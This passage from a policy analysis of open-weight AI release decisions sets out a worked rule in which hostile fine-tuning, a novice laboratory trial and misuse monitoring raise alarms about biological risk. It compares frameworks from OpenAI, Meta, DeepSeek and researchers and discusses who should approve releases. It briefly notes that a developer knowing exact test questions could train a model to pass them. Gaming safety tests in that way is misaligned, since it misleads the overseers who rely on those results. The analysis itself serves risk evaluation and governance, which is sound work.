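| Hostile fine-tuning | The developer and 20 vetted outside teams make the model as capable as they can in biology, and do the same to the two strongest open models. A lead of more than 5 points on unpublished tests is an alarm. |
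| Laboratory trial | Novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks with either the unfiltered model or the best open model. A statistically significant advantage for the new model is an alarm. |
| Monitoring | Investigators keep the records listed earlier. Six or more serious attempts at biological misuse are an alarm. |
| Release | No alarms by the review date |
| Refusal | One or more alarms. The model stays hosted, and the developer looks again after 12 months. |
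| Review date | 1 September, with one extension of up to two months to finish a named test |
| Early review, within 14 days | A rival publishes weights that score within 5 points of this model on the same tests; someone steals the weights; or investigators confirm that a user got serious help with a weapon |

Under the rule, one alarm is enough to keep the model hosted. To see why, suppose for illustration that hostile fine-tuning catches 40% of dangerous models, monitoring catches 50% and the trial catches 36%. Each also gives a false alarm for 5% of safe models, and their mistakes are independent.

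| Alarms needed to keep the model hosted | Dangerous models caught | Safe models held back | QOV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 81% | 14% | 29.7 |
| Any two | 38% | 0.7% | 18.8 |
| All three | 7% | 0.01% | 3.7 |

If the developer required all three alarms, quasi-option value (QOV) would be below the delay cost of 10, and the developer would do better to release on 1 March. Requiring a second alarm reduces QOV more than dropping any one test would.

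If the developer refuses release after a single alarm, it will hold back one in seven safe models. A model that raises an alarm has about a 39% chance of being dangerous, so it is still more likely to be safe, and the developer therefore reconsiders the refusal after 12 months. In that time it could repeat the test that raised the alarm or train a version that knows less biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering biology out of training data has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous topics, although one attempt failed on gpt-oss. Even a model with no such knowledge could answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or paper to read. The developer would therefore have to test the new version with documents and web search available.

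The laboratory trial is the hardest part to finish in six months. It would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the tasks, if the comparison group's completion rate were as low as in the 2025 trial with 153 novices. If half the comparison group completed the tasks, about 270 people would be enough. Easier tasks therefore make the deadline more realistic, but they are less like the work a real attacker would have to do. The 36% detection rate assumes that the developer settles for a smaller trial.

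The vetted teams work on a copy that stays on the developer's servers, because if each of the 20 teams downloaded the weights and had a 1% chance of leaking them, there would be an 18% chance of at least one leak. *Open Technical Problems* notes that a developer who offers fine-tuning as a step towards release will usually want to leave the training data unrestricted, so that it can see realistic misuse. If the model is capable in biology, unrestricted fine-tuning could give a real attacker the help the developer is trying to withhold. Vetting avoids this, but the developer then learns less about how hostile strangers would behave.

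Under the rule, a rival's release leads to a review instead of automatic publication of the developer's own weights, because the rival's model may provide most of the same benefits with little of the harm. Automatic publication would also let one careless developer set off several releases.

### What existing proposals and policies supply

Researchers, companies and governments have written down most of these parts, though rarely all together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for severe risks, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta announced in August 2026 a new procedure for its releases.

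| Proposal or policy | Parts it supplies |
|---|---|
| Commey | Evidence about which groups gain from release and how soon, the period over which to judge the effects, and events that reopen the decision |
| Özcan and colleagues | Risk thresholds and test methods from government AI institutes, with access for vetted researchers to models above the thresholds |
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds, reports on capabilities and safeguards, and reassessment when new data appear |
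| Axios, on Meta | Safety criteria that the company's independent board approves, and a check on whether each release meets them |
| DeepSeek's release policy | Findings that lead to release, further analysis or refusal, based on comparisons with other models |
| NTIA's advice to the US government | Indicators, thresholds and responses prepared in advance |

Commey gives the fullest list of events that would reopen the decision. Besides new foreign weights, it includes a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and failure to put promised protections in place. The last matters for biology, where a developer might release weights expecting suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Commey also wants any early access for defenders tied to milestones, such as tested patches, so that they cannot keep that access without producing protection.

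In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose keeping most models open and restricting those that exceed a safety threshold. Credentialed researchers could download a restricted model under conditions like those UK Biobank sets for sharing medical data with approved scientists, or use it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Developers would support a release with a safety case, a structured argument that links specific safety claims to evidence. The paper also suggests that better tracing or watermarking might one day allow more capable models to be released, so such an advance could be an event that reopens the decision. It accepts that some models might never qualify for open release. A developer that reaches this conclusion about a model should call its decision a refusal, so that nobody plans for a later release.

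OpenAI's framework suits hosted models better than published weights. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, biological and cyber misuse seem relatively low-stakes for a model behind an API, because the company would probably notice small-scale misuse first and could withdraw the model, but that reasoning fails once the weights are public. The commentary also calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" from safeguards against misuse, so outsiders may not be able to tell from the framework which finding would permit a release.

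The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust the framework's requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. That proviso is a sensible limit on a trigger based on rivals' releases. These terms may soon change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

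Meta's releases in 2026 show why outsiders need to know which finding decides whether a model's weights are released. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*, Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that the first Muse Spark model had raised concerns in early training, "particularly around bio risk". Meta kept that model's weights closed in April. Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) reports that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted model on 5 August and, five days later, promised open weights for a version of it. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 71 days after the hosted launch.

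Better safeguards, a less capable version or stronger rival models could each have justified the change, but they would imply different decisions about the next model. In September Meta would not say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). It has also kept its stronger Muse Wonder model closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). A company that promises weights five days after a hosted launch has had little time to learn from users, so any evidence that could stop the release must come from earlier tests or arrive after the promise.

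Neither company committed to a release date. Altman gave none when he delayed gpt-oss, and Meta promised its weights "in coming weeks" and released them just over nine weeks later.

The law mostly adds duties about evidence. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some requirements, but Constantin notes that the exemption does not cover frontier models. Developers can hardly monitor open weights after release, so the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act encourages safeguards, documentation and warnings to users beforehand, as Özcan and colleagues explain. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit this code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In the United States, a draft from the standards agency NIST calls for tests specific to each kind of misuse and for attention to marginal risk, which would help a developer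 choose which question to ask.

### Who should decide?

A developer that earns money from hosted access has a reason to wait too long. Commey points out that restricting access protects its subscriptions, its usage data and its hold over customers, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A developer can also have a reason to release too early, because open weights can win users, undercut a competitor's product and set a technical standard, while other people suffer the misuse.

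Either incentive can make evidence worthless to a developer. Suppose a developer values the benefits of release in full but would pay for only a tenth of the harm. A dangerous release would be worth 90 − 60 = 30 to it, so it would publish even if tests proved the model dangerous. Now suppose another developer would pay for all the harm but would also lose 95 in hosted revenue by publishing. It would refuse to publish even if tests proved the model safe, because 90 − 95 is negative. QOV is zero for both developers, although society would still gain from the evidence.

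Companies differ in whether they lean toward releasing weights or waiting. Patience argues that publishing weights costs Meta little revenue because Meta earns its money from advertising, while its rivals sell access to their models. But Meta loses data on how people use the published model.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks companies already have enough reason to be careful because they would face serious legal and financial consequences if their models caused harm, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited Meta's decision to delay Muse by several months for safety testing. His argument is stronger for hosted models than for open weights. A victim may be unable to prove which downloaded model an attacker used, and harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe could exceed what a company can pay.

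At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the reports and advises leaders on whether a model is safe enough to deploy (OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*), but the leaders make the final decision (The Decoder). In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss without external oversight and by comparing it with other models, which is "a moving target". Meta's independent board is further from management. Patience calls it a meaningful concession for a company controlled by its founder, but wrote in August that the real test would come when Meta considered releasing a frontier model. Company directors also have commercial interests to consider, so their approval is a weaker check than approval by a body with no stake in the product.

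For the worked rule, the best arrangement is probably for the developer to run the tests and an outside panel to approve the terms before the wait begins. The panel would also have to approve any change to the terms and confirm whether the findings met them. In the running example, a month of extra review would lose at most about 1.7, while preventing managers from demanding a second alarm would gain about 10.9.

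Outside review has other drawbacks. The panel needs access to the unfiltered model, which gives thieves another target, and few people can judge both biology and AI. Reviewers may also be too cautious, since the public would blame them for a disaster but would hardly notice the benefits lost by holding a model back. The fixed review date and single extension limit how long they can delay a decision. Paying reviewers from a common fund would make them less dependent on the company they review.

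Publishing the evidence lets people outside the panel check it, but they need to see it before the weights are released. OpenAI publishes its safety findings with each frontier release. That can work for a hosted model, but with open weights any criticism would come too late. The worked rule should therefore require publication 30 days before release (another illustrative number).

Publishing everything would be unwise for biology. An attacker could learn from detailed results which tasks the model does well, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them. The developer could instead publish the question, thresholds, dates and summary results, and give the test questions and individual cases only to the panel. It would also have to remove users' personal details from anything it shared.
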